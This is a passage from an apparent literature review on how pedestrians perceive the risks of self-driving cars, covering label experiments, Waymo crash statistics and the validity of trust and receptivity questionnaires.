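Automation alone doesn't seem to have worried people. As passengers, they rated the risk of trains with and without a driver almost the same (1.71 and 1.72), far below the 3.18 for a self-driving car. The researchers suggest that people are used to driverless trains, such as those on London's Docklands Light Railway. Familiarity may be only part of the reason, because trains also run on their own tracks, away from other traffic. The ratings did not closely match casualty figures. Respondents thought cycling was riskier than motorcycling, although motorcyclists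 in Britain are more likely to be killed or seriously injured.

Perceived risk as a pedestrian was also related to whether people would accept the cars at all. With each extra point on the pedestrian rating, the odds that someone opposed self-driving cars outright, rather than being uncertain about them, roughly doubled (odds ratio 2.09). The passenger rating did not significantly predict outright opposition, so polls that ask only about riding could miss this link. The odds ratio is imprecise, however, because only 3% of the sample, fewer than 30 people, were opposed.

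### The same car with a different label

The British respondents had to imagine the cars. They would have rated the risk lower if they pictured a careful car that always stops than if they pictured a faulty prototype. Their ratings therefore combine beliefs about how the cars drive with feelings about a computer being in control. Gill, Bigazzi and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomy bias*, separated the two by showing people identical footage under different labels. They use "autonomy bias" for the change in a person's ratings that comes from the label alone.

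The researchers picked eight clips from 3,176 encounters filmed at Vancouver crosswalks without traffic lights. In each clip, a pedestrian met a dark, recent saloon car that could pass as self-driving, though a person was driving it. The passing time (also called post-encroachment time) was under two seconds in three clips, between two and three seconds in three, and between three and four seconds in two.

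They then recruited people in British Columbia through Facebook and Instagram in late 2021, with an advertisement that didn't mention self-driving cars. Participants read a cover story saying that engineers had fitted several cars with self-driving equipment and tested them on city streets, with a driver on board for emergencies. This explained why the cars looked ordinary and had somebody at the wheel. *Perceived Safety and Comfort of Pedestrian Interactions with Self-driving Vehicles* (Gill, Bigazzi and colleagues, 2023) gives the cover story in full.

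Each participant watched all eight clips. For each person, the survey software labelled the vehicle as self-driving in four randomly chosen clips and as regular in the other four. After each clip, participants rated four statements from −10 (strongly disagree) to 10 (strongly agree): that the vehicle yielded, that it should have yielded, that "the pedestrian felt comfortable in this crossing", and that the risk of injury was low. The researchers combined the two statements about yielding into one score.

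At the end, the researchers revealed the deception and asked for permission to use the answers. Of the 1,133 people who remained after the data checks, 102 said they had not been fooled. But 60 of those had already described differences between the "self-driving" and "regular" cars, so the researchers kept them and excluded only the other 42, leaving 1,091 people. One participant admitted seeing "differences that I now know do not exist". Some complained that the researchers had chosen bad drivers to play the self-driving cars, and others complained that they had chosen good ones. By chance, some people's four "self-driving" clips would have shown better or worse driving than their other four, but these differences cancel out across the whole sample.

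The researchers estimated the label's effect with a model that accounted for the clip, the passing time and each person's general tendency to give high or low ratings. On the scale from −10 to 10, the self-driving label lowered the comfort rating by 0.45 points on average, while each extra second of passing time raised it by 1.12 points. The label therefore reduced comfort by as much as if the car had passed 0.4 seconds closer to the pedestrian (0.45 ÷ 1.12).

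| Rating | Average effect of the label | Effect of one more second | Label effect in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian's comfort | −0.45 | 1.12 | −0.40 |
| Adequate yielding | −0.35 | 1.40 | −0.25 |
| Low risk of injury | −0.20 | 1.75 | −0.11 |

All three average effects are statistically significant but small. For comparison, an earlier study by the same group found that human-driven cars had to leave pedestrians 1.2 seconds more time than bicycles did for pedestrians to feel equally comfortable.

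When told that a computer was driving, participants thought the crossing was less comfortable but hardly more likely to cause injury. This fits the distinction between feeling and judgement, but it is weak evidence because the effects on comfort and judged risk differ by only a quarter of a point. Participants were also rating how comfortable somebody else felt, and had no reason to feel afraid themselves.

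### How much people differed

The effect seemed to vary widely from person to person. Gill and colleagues used the comfort ratings to class 41% of people as sceptics, for whom the label lowered comfort as much as losing at least a second of passing time would. They classed 34% as optimists, for whom it raised comfort as much as gaining at least a second would, and the other 25% as neutral. They concluded that self-driving cars would have to leave 3.7 seconds more than human drivers for 85% of people to find the crossing equally comfortable.

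These figures probably exaggerate the variation. The researchers estimated each person's bias from only eight ratings, four under each label, so the estimates are very noisy. Their average standard error, which is the typical size of a chance error, is 3.16 points for comfort, or about 2.8 seconds. If everyone had the same bias of −0.4 seconds and the chance errors followed a normal distribution, about 42% of people would still look like sceptics, 31% like optimists and 27% like neutrals, which is almost the split the researchers report.

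Some of the variation between people is real, since 13.5% of the individual estimates for comfort differed significantly from zero, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance. Removing the estimated noise reduces the standard deviation from 3.4 seconds to a little under 2 seconds. On that basis, self-driving cars would need to leave 2 to 2.5 seconds more to satisfy 85% of people. The correction is rough, but 3.7 seconds is almost certainly too high.

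Participants had also said at the start how anxious or enthusiastic they felt about self-driving cars. If stated concern shaped how people see a particular crossing, anxious people should have judged the "self-driving" clips much more harshly than enthusiasts did. The correlation between stated attitudes and these judgments was only 0.1. Correcting for noise in the individual estimates would raise it to about 0.2, which is still low. Men reported more enthusiasm for the cars than other participants, but they judged the "self-driving" clips more harshly once the model adjusted for their other characteristics. The researchers suggest that men may have expected more of the technology and so been more disappointed by ordinary driving, or may have overstated their enthusiasm.

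### Why the two studies seem to disagree

People in the British survey thought self-driving cars were less risky to walk near than human-driven ones, but in the Canadian experiment the self-driving label made the same crossing look slightly worse. The main reason is probably that the experiment removed the advantage people expect from self-driving cars. Many of the British respondents who wrote comments thought driverless cars would be safer, and worried more about how human drivers would behave around them. Respondents who expect a self-driving car to keep to the speed limit and stop every time will rate it as less risky. In the Canadian clips, however, people drove the "self-driving" cars, so the cars behaved like any human-driven car, and in six of the eight clips they passed within three seconds of the pedestrian.

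Both results can therefore be true of the same person, who may believe that self-driving cars drive more carefully and also feel uneasy when a computer does exactly what a human driver would have done. A survey rating reflects both, and for British pedestrians in 2016 the belief in careful driving seems to have outweighed the unease. Labelling isolates the unease, but it can't show how people would rate a real robotaxi that drives differently from a human.

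The disagreement is also smaller than it first appears. The Canadian injury rating is the closest to the British question, and the label changed its average by just 1% of the scale's length. The British difference for pedestrians was about 5% of the scale.

Other differences between the studies could matter too. The Uber crash happened between them. The British advertisement said the survey was about autonomous vehicles, which may have attracted enthusiasts, while the Canadian advertisement did not reveal the subject. British respondents rated their own risk in an area full of self-driving cars, whereas the Canadians rated a stranger's risk at one crossing. The Canadians also believed that a driver was ready to take over, so the experiment may underestimate the reaction to an empty car. The same project found that a large majority of participants wanted self-driving cars to have a human "driver"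 present.

Researchers could test the main explanation by filming both real robotaxis and human-driven cars and labelling half of each as self-driving. If people expect careful driving and the robotaxis provide it, the robotaxi clips should get better ratings under either label. The self-driving label would still lower the ratings slightly.

### What pedestrians say they fear

A rating of 3.2 does not show what people think might go wrong. In *A qualitative focus groups study to identify how pedestrians perceive the arrival*, Schwartz and Gronier (2025) asked 14 people about this in two online groups. The Luxembourg-based researchers ran the groups in French in April 2021 and asked participants to imagine that self-driving cars would arrive in their town the following year.

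Participants feared that a car might not detect a pedestrian, or might detect one too late. They worried about bugs, machine failures, network outages and hackers taking over the controls. They also doubted that software could predict everything people do, such as a child suddenly throwing a ball into the road. Some expected trouble from mixing self-driving cars with human drivers. Participants also asked who would be responsible after a crash, and how a car would choose if it could not avoid hitting someone.

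Participants repeatedly brought up the missing driver. They said that when they cross today, they check whether the driver is on the phone, is paying attention or has started to slow down. One said that a wave of the hand gives them confidence because "I know that we have seen each other". Without a driver, they thought, it would be harder to anticipate what the car will do. They wanted a replacement signal, and of the 20 displays the researchers showed them, they most liked one that projects a green crossing onto the road.

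Nearly all of these fears are about how likely a collision is, or about not being able to tell how likely it is. Participants said much less about how bad it would be, perhaps because everyone already knows how badly a car can hurt someone. One of the few comments on severity was a suggestion to put airbags on the outside of the vehicle. In Slovic's terms, their fears are mostly about the unknown, because they can't see what the car has detected, don't know how it decides and have never watched one fail. Some comments in the Canadian survey were similar, including one from a participant who had heard that the cars don't recognise people of colour as people.

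Some participants also saw advantages, expecting self-driving cars to respect speed limits, give way more reliably and never drive drunk or tired. Because the study had only 14 volunteers, it can show which fears exist but not how common they are. Most participants had also never encountered a self-driving car, and people who regularly cross in front of robotaxis may have quite different complaints.

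### How often robotaxis injure pedestrians

One participant in Luxembourg wanted to know whether there would be fewer accidents. The most detailed answer so far comes from the robotaxi company Waymo (2026), which compares its driverless cars with human drivers in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Over 220.6 million miles up to March 2026, its cars were in six injury crashes involving pedestrians, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault. The company estimates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had 81, so its cars had 93% fewer.

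A September update extended the record to June 2026 and 271 million miles. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports that the cars had 841 fewer injury crashes of all kinds than human drivers would have had, with a greater advantage for pedestrians and cyclists. DoNews' *Waymo自动驾驶出租车事故率较人类司机低95%* (2026), an automatically generated news brief, again gives 93% for pedestrians.

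Six crashes is a small number, so chance could have affected it. If the estimate of 81 is right, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 84% to 97%. Waymo raised that estimate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the estimate would be about 55, and Waymo's cars would still have had 89% fewer crashes. Waymo also adjusts for where in each city its cars drive, but not for the time of day, which also affects crash rates.

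Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found a smaller advantage for crashes in general. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). These figures are not specific to pedestrians, so they can't be used to check the 93% figure.

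Waymo's injury record is consistent with the British pedestrians' ratings and at odds with most polls. However, it covers only one company's cars, and people asked about "self-driving cars" may be thinking of any make. It also counts injuries per mile driven, while a pedestrian at the kerb is judging the danger of one crossing. Converting one into the other requires knowing how often people cross in front of the cars.

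News reports may also influence perceived risk more than crash rates do. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man in Dallas died in August 2026 after a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo's figures cover an earlier period and do not include Dallas. Someone who read only the headline might remember the crash as a death involving a robotaxi. Better statistics may do little to change perceived risk, because the people who ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk already believed that it killed hardly anyone in an average year.

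## Questionnaires written for pedestrians, and whether concern differs from distrust

The Luxembourg participants brought up hackers, missed detections, the absence of a driver and legal responsibility within a few hours, and a single rating of fear or risk can't distinguish between these concerns. Researchers have written longer questionnaires for pedestrians, with several statements on each theme. Nearly all of them measure trust, acceptance or receptivity (a pedestrian's readiness to share the road with self-driving cars and cross in front of them). Hardly any of the statements are about worry. Studying concern with these scales therefore means treating a low score as a sign of concern, which works only if concern and distrust are the same thing.

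### The Pedestrian Receptivity Questionnaire

The best-known scale is the Pedestrian Receptivity Questionnaire for Fully Autonomous Vehicles (PRQF). In *Development and validation of a questionnaire to assess pedestrian receptivity*, Deb, Strawderman and colleagues (2017) presented 16 statements to 482 people in the United States, aged 18 to 71, in an online survey. People rate each statement from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree").

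*French Adaptation and Validation of the Pedestrian Receptivity Questionnaire* (Gronier, Schwartz and Latour, 2022) traces the questionnaire's ideas to models of why people adopt new technology. The oldest, the Technology Acceptance Model of 1989, explains adoption by how useful and easy to use people think a product is. Later models added the opinions of friends and family, and one adapted the approach to drivers. But a pedestrian doesn't use a self-driving car, so Deb and colleagues asked about crossing in front of one. They wrote five statements on attitude, three on social norms (what people close to the respondent think), three on trust, two on whether the cars are compatible with existing traffic, two on how effective they are, and one on both compatibility and effectiveness.

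Deb and colleagues then ran a principal component analysis, which is closely related to factor analysis and combines the answers into a few weighted sums that capture as much of the variation as possible. The statements fell into three groups, which the researchers called safety, interaction and compatibility, rather than the five expected if they measured five distinct views. A confirmatory factor analysis supported the three groups, and each had a Cronbach's alpha between 0.7 and 0.9. One statement about effectiveness didn't fit any group well enough, so the researchers dropped it from that analysis, leaving 15 statements.

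Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of the Automated Vehicle Acceptance Questionnaire for Pedestrians (AVAQ-P)*, reprint several of the original statements. "FAV" stands for fully autonomous vehicle.

| Subscale | Statements | Original themes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 4 | Attitude (2), social norms (1), effectiveness (1) | "People who are important to me and/or influence my behavior trust FAVs" |
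| Interaction | 8 | Attitude (3), trust (3), social norms (2) | "I would feel safe to cross roads in front of FAVs" |
| Compatibility | 3 | Compatibility (2), shared with effectiveness (1) | "FAV is compatible with all aspects of transportation system in my area" |

The subscale names can mislead. The safety subscale covers how well self-driving cars will work on public roads in general, so the statement about feeling safe while crossing belongs to the interaction subscale. That subscale covers respondents' own confidence in front of a self-driving car, including whether they would be comfortable with loved ones crossing or with checking email while crossing.

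None of the 16 statements is about whether the respondent is worried. Only one is worded negatively, and it is about whether other people would advise against crossing. A low score therefore means the respondent disagreed with favourable statements, perhaps because they were afraid, had no opinion, or found it silly to call crossing a road pleasant.

### Scoring one respondent

*Investigating the effects of open versus closed systems on trust* (Nutt, 2019) used a scoring method from Deb and colleagues, which averages the answers within each subscale and then adds the three averages. Suppose Tom has read that self-driving cars crash less often than human drivers, but he doesn't want to walk in front of one. If he gives a 6 to the negatively worded statement, the researcher subtracts it from 8 and counts it as a 2.

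| Subscale | Tom's answers | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 6, 5, 5, 4 | 5.0 |
| Interaction | 3, 3, 2, 2, 3, 4, 1, and 2 after reversal | 2.5 |
| Compatibility | 4, 3, 5 | 4.0 |
| Total | | 11.5 |

Totals range from 3 to 21. The 399 Americans in Nutt's survey averaged 13.69, with a standard deviation of 3.74, so Tom's 11.5 is about 0.6 standard deviations below that average. But someone who thinks the cars will make the roads more dangerous (2.5 on safety) and would still happily step out in front of one (5.0 on interaction) also gets 11.5 if their compatibility score is 4.0. The total therefore hides differences in willingness to cross in front of the cars, which matter most to a researcher studying how people cross.

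The total also gives the statements unequal weight. Raising one compatibility answer by a point adds 0.33 to the total, but raising an interaction answer by a point adds only 0.125. Compatibility makes up a third of the total, although it was the only subscale that did not predict intention to cross in Deb and colleagues' data. The interaction score alone is a better choice for studies of crossing, but several of its statements ask about crossing, so some link with crossing intentions is built in.

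### The French versions

It was not yet known whether the three subscales would appear again with other people. Gronier and colleagues, two of whom also ran the Luxembourg focus groups, had two bilingual experts translate the statements separately and then agree on a common version. The team recruited people through social networks and online advertisements and obtained 584 usable questionnaires, 63% from women.

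Their principal component analysis also gave three components, but with different contents. The first combined all the statements on attitude and trust with two on effectiveness, ten in total. The three statements on social norms, which had split between safety and interaction in the American data, formed the second, and the three on compatibility formed the third. The first French component accounted for 50.5% of the variation in the answers, and the other two for 8.6% and 7.7%. In this sample, the questionnaire therefore mostly measured how favourably people viewed self-driving cars overall.

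Gronier and colleagues nevertheless recommend returning to Deb and colleagues' original five themes. They ran confirmatory analyses on those five themes, the three American subscales and their own three components. The five-theme structure met most of their thresholds for a good fit. It missed one, because its ratio of chi-squared (a measure of misfit) to degrees of freedom was 4.87 and they wanted it below 3.

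This is weaker support for five separate themes than it appears. Treating attitude, trust and effectiveness as one factor assumes that they correlate perfectly. A model that separates them allows any correlation, including 0.95, so it will nearly always fit at least slightly better. Good fit therefore doesn't show that the themes differ enough to justify separate scores.

Dommes and colleagues (2024) validated the questionnaire with another French sample. According to Nordhoff and colleagues, they found positive attitude, social norms and compatibility, rather than the three American subscales or the five themes. This looks very much like the three components in Gronier and colleagues' exploratory analysis. The two French studies differ mainly in what they recommend, and both suggest that French-speaking respondents don't separate trusting a self-driving car from liking the idea of one.

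The full questionnaire had an alpha of 0.93 in French, partly because it is long. With 16 statements, an average correlation of about 0.46 between pairs is enough to produce that value. The negatively worded statement was the only one whose removal would have raised alpha, and the increase would have been slight. Gronier and colleagues suggest rewording it positively because people misread negative statements more often. That would remove the only check on respondents who agree with everything, so someone who answered 6 to every statement would look enthusiastic about self-driving cars.

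### Newer scales for trust and acceptance

The PRQF has only three statements on trust, and in every analysis they grouped with statements on other topics. In *Examining pedestrians’ trust in automated vehicles based on attributes of trust*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues studied trust more closely. They used virtual reality and interviews about crossing scenarios with 36 people, and identified eight attributes of trust.

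*Development of a measurement instrument for pedestrians' initial trust in automated vehicles* (2024) presents the Pedestrians' Initial Trust Questionnaire for AVs (PITQA), a scale based on a survey of 436 pedestrians. Initial trust is the trust people have before they have experience with the cars. The scale has seven constructs. One is a person's general readiness to trust. Others are about the car: its reliability, dependability and competence (apparently one construct), how predictable it seems, and how familiar it is. The last three, care/harm, authority/subversion and sanctity/degradation, take their names from moral foundations theory, which explains moral judgements by a few basic concerns such as protecting others from harm.

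These moral constructs are the most original part of the PITQA. A pedestrian could think a self-driving car is reliable and still feel it is wrong to let a machine make decisions that can kill. On the PRQF, that objection would only lower the total. The PITQA also separates reliability from predictability, which matter differently at the kerb because a car that never hits anyone may still be hard to predict.

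The researchers fitted the model with partial least squares, which weights the answers so that the constructs predict initial trust as well as possible. This method puts less emphasis than confirmatory factor analysis on whether the model reproduces all the correlations between statements. The results therefore show that the seven constructs help predict initial trust, but they are weaker evidence that people hold seven separate views. A University of Nottingham thesis, *Investigating pedestrians trust in automated vehicles* (2024), reports that a machine learning model also identified these constructs.

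The AVAQ-P is broader and measures acceptance as a person's intention to share the road with self-driving cars. Nordhoff and colleagues chose this measure because, they argue, many pedestrians will share streets with the cars without ever crossing right in front of one. They started from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs and put safety and trust at the bottom, followed by expected benefits, comfort and pleasure, social influence and, at the top, mental well-being. In 2023 they surveyed people in Germany before and after showing them short videos of an automated vehicle in a shared street, and 136 respondents remained after quality checks.

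The needs did not come out as planned. In the principal component analysis, statements about safety, comfort, relaxation and usefulness all grouped together, and so did "I would trust the automated vehicle". The researchers called the group performance expectancy. Another group, which they labelled trust, consisted of statements about stepping out on purpose, giving way and paying no attention to the cars, and it did not survive the confirmatory analysis. The final model has five factors:

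| Factor | Statements | Alpha before the videos |
|---|---|---|
| Performance expectancy | 10 | 0.95 |
| Social influence | 3 | 0.87 |
| Detection of pedestrians by the car | 2 | 0.79 |
| Affinity for technology | 7 | 0.95 |
| Intention to share the road | 2 | 0.98 |

The fit is mediocre by Nordhoff and colleagues' own standards. The comparative fit index, where 1 is perfect, was 0.89, below their target of at least 0.95. The root mean square error of approximation, where 0 is perfect, was 0.10, above their limit of 0.08. Only the typical gap between actual and predicted correlations, at 0.06, was within its limit. One detection statement also had a loading of 1.01 before the videos. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in answers that the factor explains, which here would be an impossible 102%. This is usually a sign that a factor has too few statements or the sample is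 too small. Gronier and colleagues cite a rule of at least five respondents per statement, but the German study began with 44 statements and had about three respondents for each.

The detection factor is still a useful addition because it covers what pedestrians seem to care about most, which is whether the car notices them and stops. It has only two statements, though, and needs to be developed further, as the researchers recommend, before anyone relies on it.

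### A questionnaire about habits on foot

Some people step into small gaps whatever is coming. To allow for this, researchers often add the Pedestrian Behaviour Questionnaire (PBQ), which measures habits on foot and does not ask what people think of self-driving cars. Deb and colleagues developed it for the United States in a separate paper in 2017, building on a French scale. The short version has 20 statements, which people rate from 1 ("very infrequently or never") to 6 ("very often or always"). These examples come from the version that Ye and colleagues used in the truck study:

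| Subscale | Example |
|---|---|
| Violations | "I cross diagonally to save time" |
| Errors | "I run across the street without looking because I am in a hurry" |
| Lapses | "I forget to look before crossing because I am thinking about something else" |
| Aggressive behaviours | "I cross very slowly to annoy a driver" |
| Positive behaviours | "I thank the driver who stopped to let me cross" |

Each of the five subscales has four statements. The researcher reverses the scores for the positive statements, averages each subscale and adds the five averages. Totals run from 5 to 30, and a higher total means riskier habits. Nutt's respondents averaged 11.66, well below the midpoint of 17.5.

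Some statements are hard to apply to a self-driving car because they are about thanking or annoying the driver. One of the error statements, about crossing in front of oncoming vehicles because they will probably stop, also includes a belief about traffic. A person might believe this about robotaxis but not about human drivers, or the reverse. One of the positive behaviours is letting a car go first despite having the right of way, which is close to the waiting that crossing studies try to predict.

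Researchers disagree about whether risky habits go with a better opinion of self-driving cars. Deb and colleagues found that people with more violations, lapses and aggression felt more confident about crossing in front of one. In Nutt's survey, the correlation between the PBQ total and trust was 0.20. Gronier and colleagues found no significant correlation between any part of the PBQ and any part of the PRQF.

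The French translation of the PBQ was less reliable than the English version, with an alpha of 0.53 for errors compared with 0.73, and this kind of noise weakens correlations. But it can't explain the whole difference. The noise would have reduced a true correlation of 0.3 between errors and receptivity to about 0.21, and with 584 respondents, even a correlation of about 0.08 would have been significant. Any real link in the sample was therefore weak, so researchers cannot infer what pedestrians think of self-driving cars from how they usually cross.

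### Whether concern is just low trust

Many researchers and pollsters treat trust and concern as opposite ends of one scale. In AAA's yearly question, respondents can't choose both "afraid" and "would trust it". Nordhoff and colleagues' trust items include a reverse-scored statement about being afraid that the car would make decisions the respondent couldn't change. Ye and colleagues measured trust in ordinary trucks with three statements about the dangers of trucks, one of which begins "I am concerned that", and presumably reversed the answers.

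There are good reasons to think that concern and trust lie on a single line. Attitude, trust and effectiveness merged in both French studies, and safety, comfort and trust merged in the German one. Receptivity is also hard to distinguish from trust. In Nutt's survey, the PRQF total correlated at 0.77 with agreement that "I will trust the vehicle in the scenario". Noise in both measures makes this an underestimate. If the single rating had a reliability of 0.8 (a guess) and the PRQF had the 0.93 of the French version, the correlation without noise would be about 0.90. People seem to form one overall opinion of self-driving cars and answer most questions from it. If worry is part of that opinion, a separate concern scale would only measure the same opinion with the sign reversed.

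A scale that treats concern as the opposite of trust would misdescribe some people. Suppose Carla has crossed in front of robotaxis every day for a year, and they have always stopped for her. She trusts their sensors more than she trusts most drivers' eyes, but she worries that someone could hack a whole fleet, and that if a car did hit her, the operator and the software supplier would blame each other for years. She has high trust and high concern. David is sure that the sensors miss things, but the robotaxis near his flat drive slowly and he hardly thinks about them, so his trust and concern are both low.

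A defender of the single line could reply that Carla trusts the sensors but not the company's security or the courts, so her answers differ because the questions are about different things, not because worry differs from distrust. This reply works quite well for hacking. If trust is the expectation that the car will behave safely when she depends on it, a car that a stranger might take over does not fully deserve it. The reply works less well for liability, because Carla can be certain that the car will stop and still dread the legal fight if it doesn't. It also doesn't explain David's case, because his low trust and low concern are about the same sensors.

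Whether concern differs from distrust affects how well a concern score can predict the way people cross. Carla's worries give her little reason to wait for a longer gap, because they are hardly about the car in front of her. If she reports concern in a survey and then steps out confidently, her answer was still honest, and the scale may have worked well but measured something that doesn't affect that decision.

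In the German data, expecting to be seen seems to differ from feeling at ease. Before the videos, respondents' average agreement was 5.83 out of 7 that the car would correctly recognise them, but only 3.85 that they would feel safer if the vehicles around them were automated. The wording may explain part of this difference, because "I expect the automated vehicle to stop" can be a prediction or a demand. Someone who thinks the car should stop would agree even if they doubted that it would.

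Feelings may also need more than one measure. *Assessing Pedestrians’ Perceptions and Willingness to Interact with Autonomous Vehicles*, from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, lists both fear and wariness of new technology as significant predictors in the same model. Two measures of the same feeling would not usually both be significant. But the listed predictors don't include trust, so the result doesn't show whether fear predicts anything that distrust doesn't.

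### Testing whether two scales measure different things

Evidence that two scales measure different things is called discriminant validity. The most common test compares how much a construct overlaps with the statements used to measure it and how much it overlaps with another construct. If it overlaps more with the other construct, the two scales probably measure the same thing.

The calculation starts by averaging the squared loadings. For Ye and colleagues' four statements on perceived risk, this average, called the average variance extracted, is 0.52, which means the construct accounts for 52% of the variation in its own statements. The square root of 0.52 is 0.72. Perceived risk passes the test if, when it is paired with each other construct, both constructs' square roots are larger than the correlation between them, ignoring minus signs.

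| Study | Pair of constructs | Square roots | Correlation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Trust in automated trucks and perceived risk | 0.79 and 0.72 | −0.12 | Passes easily |
| Ye and colleagues | Trust in automated trucks and understanding of automated driving | 0.79 and 0.78 | 0.77 | Barely passes |
| Ye and colleagues | Trust in automated trucks and trust in automated driving | 0.79 and 0.78 | 0.76 | Barely passes |
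| Nordhoff and colleagues | Performance expectancy and social influence | 0.81 and 0.84 | 0.42 | Passes |
| Nordhoff and colleagues | Performance expectancy and detection | 0.81 and 0.84 | 0.14 or 0.19 | Passes easily |
| Nordhoff and colleagues | Performance expectancy and intention | 0.81 and 0.97 | 0.43 | Passes |

The German figures are from before the videos. Two row labels in that table seem to be swapped, so the correlation with detection could be either of two values, but the result is the same either way.

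In the truck study, trust is barely distinguishable from self-rated knowledge. People who said they understood automated driving also tended to say they trusted automated trucks, and the two measures pass the test for being distinct by only a hundredth. That test is known to be lenient, so a narrow pass isn't convincing. Trust and perceived risk share only about 1% of their variance (0.12 squared). If concern were simply distrust, people who trust the trucks should see much less danger in crossing in front of them.

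One possible explanation is that some people tend to agree with whatever they read. The trust statements were favourable to the trucks and the risk statements unfavourable, so a person who agrees with everything scores high on both. This can make a strong negative correlation look weaker. Suppose the true correlation between trust and risk were −0.8, and the habit of agreeing added 0.3 units of variance to each score for every unit of variance from real differences between people. The observed correlation would then be (−0.8 + 0.3) / (1 + 0.3), or about −0.38.

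A wording effect like this can even produce a factor. Gronier and colleagues cite work by Lewis and Sauro on a ten-item questionnaire about how easy a system is to use. The structure that held up best separated the positively worded statements from the negatively worded ones. If a researcher words all the trust statements positively and all the concern statements negatively, factor analysis may well return two factors even when each person's answers reflect a single opinion.

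In the truck study, the correlations limit how strong the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content can have been. Participants also rated their lapses and positive behaviours by agreeing or disagreeing, and those two scores correlate at −0.73. Even if the true correlation were −1, the habit could have added at most about 16% to each score's variance, because a stronger habit would have pulled the correlation closer to zero than −0.73. A habit of that strength would turn a true correlation of about −0.30 between trust and perceived risk into the observed −0.12. If people agree roughly equally readily with all kinds of statement, as this calculation assumes, trust and perceived risk shared at most 9% of their variance.

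Trust and perceived risk did differ in this study, but much of the difference came from the study's design. The trust statements were about automated trucks in general, while most of the risk statements were about the crossing people had just seen in the video. One risk statement was that an accident there would have very serious consequences, which is true of any truck, however much a person trusts it. Perceived risk also differs from concern, as the examples of the calm Ben and the frightened Anna showed.

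None of these questionnaires scores worry separately, so their correlation tables can't show whether concern is distinct from distrust. Nordhoff and colleagues included one statement about being afraid, but it was dropped in the first stage of their analysis, when they removed statements that belonged to no group or to several. This would be expected if worry were a separate construct with only one statement to represent it, or if the statement were a badly worded one about trust. They also mention an earlier scale by Qu and colleagues (2019) that covers people's concerns about self-driving cars and the benefits they see in them, but perceived benefits are not the same as trust.

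A better test would ask the same people about trust and concern on the same topics. For detection, hacking and liability, a researcher could write two statements about trust and two about worry, with one of each pair worded positively, such as "I am relaxed about hackers taking over these cars" alongside "I worry that hackers will take over these cars". If trust and worry correlated almost perfectly within each topic, concern would be the same thing as distrust. Concern would be a separate construct if worries about the three topics correlated with one another but still differed from trust in each. Judging by the results so far, general liking probably explains most of the differences between people, and worry explains a smaller part that current scales miss.

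### Measuring concern with one question

Most pollsters measure concern with a single question, which is quick to answer and, if it uses the word "worried", clearly asks about worry. But average variance extracted cannot be calculated for a single question, so researchers cannot run the discriminant validity test on it. They can only report its correlation with a trust scale, and a low correlation could mean either that concern differs from distrust or that the answers are noisy.

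The noise also limits what a study of crossing can find. If a question about concern has a reliability of 0.6, and concern truly has a correlation of 0.4 with the gap people accept, the observed correlation would be only about 0.31 (0.4 times the square root of 0.6), even with a perfect measure of the gap. A simulator study with 30 or 40 people could easily miss a correlation that small. Nutt also worried that some participants may not know how to express their trust as one number, so the survey also asked what they would do at the crosswalk and had them fill in the PRQF.

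A general question also cannot distinguish Carla from a man who thinks the cars can't see him in the dark. A longer list of worries would distinguish them, but adding the answers into one concern score could hide the difference again. Worries about hacking and worries about being hit may be largely unrelated, in which case alpha would be low even if the statements were carefully written. For a study of crossing, one precise question, such as how worried a person is that a self-driving car would not stop for them, may be more useful than a long scale about everything that could go wrong.

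### Comparing scores between countries

A score of 4 in France is comparable to a score of 4 in the United States only if the questionnaire works the same way in both countries. Psychologists call this measurement invariance and check it in steps. The statements should form the same factors in each country, and their loadings should be about equal. Comparing averages also requires that two people with the same degree of trust give the same answer to each statement, wherever they live.

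In the PRQF, social norms are a separate factor in the French studies but not in the American one, so the American interaction score has no French counterpart. Researchers have used the PBQ more widely, in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Thailand, Vietnam, Bangladesh and Kenya, but its reliability varies a good deal. The alpha for positive behaviours was 0.58 in the original American version, 0.61 in the French version and 0.87 in the Chinese truck study, where people rated their agreement on a five-point scale instead of reporting frequency on a six-point scale.

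Translation can unintentionally change a statement's meaning. Respondents to the English PRQF judge whether the cars are compatible with local transport, while respondents to the French version judge whether the cars will be able to work with it. Someone could agree with the French statement while thinking that nothing is ready now. Nordhoff and colleagues began their German version with Google Translate and then corrected it together. "Concern" is harder to translate than most words because in English it can mean anything from mild interest to serious worry, and a translator has to choose how strong a word to use.

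The samples also differ in their share of men. Men made up 57% of Deb and colleagues' respondents and 75% of those in the truck study, but only 36% of the French sample and 40% of the German one. Men scored as more receptive in the American data, and gender made a significant difference in the French data too, so differences in raw averages would partly reflect the share of men in each sample. National pollsters can weight their samples to correct for this, but they usually ask only one question in each language and cannot check whether it works the same way everywhere. YouGov finds more unease in Britain than in seven other countries, but some of the difference may come from how readily people in each country call themselves uncomfortable.

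## What people say they would do: attitudes and crossing intentions

The simplest way to find out whether an attitude score is related to crossing is to ask people, in the same questionnaire, whether they would cross. Researchers have done this in Australia, the United States and China, mostly using a theory that predates self-driving cars.

### The theory of planned behaviour

The theory of planned behaviour, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen set out in 1991, holds that people mostly do what they intend to do, and that an intention depends on three beliefs about the action. Attitude is how good or bad the action seems to the person. The subjective norm is whether the person thinks people who matter to them would want them to do it. Perceived control is how easy the action seems and how far it seems up to them. Control also affects the action directly, because someone who intends to cross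 may still be too slow.

The woman at the kerb might think crossing in front of the robotaxi is sensible, suspect that her sister would call it reckless, and feel sure she can get across in time. Whether she intends to cross depends on how much each belief influences her.

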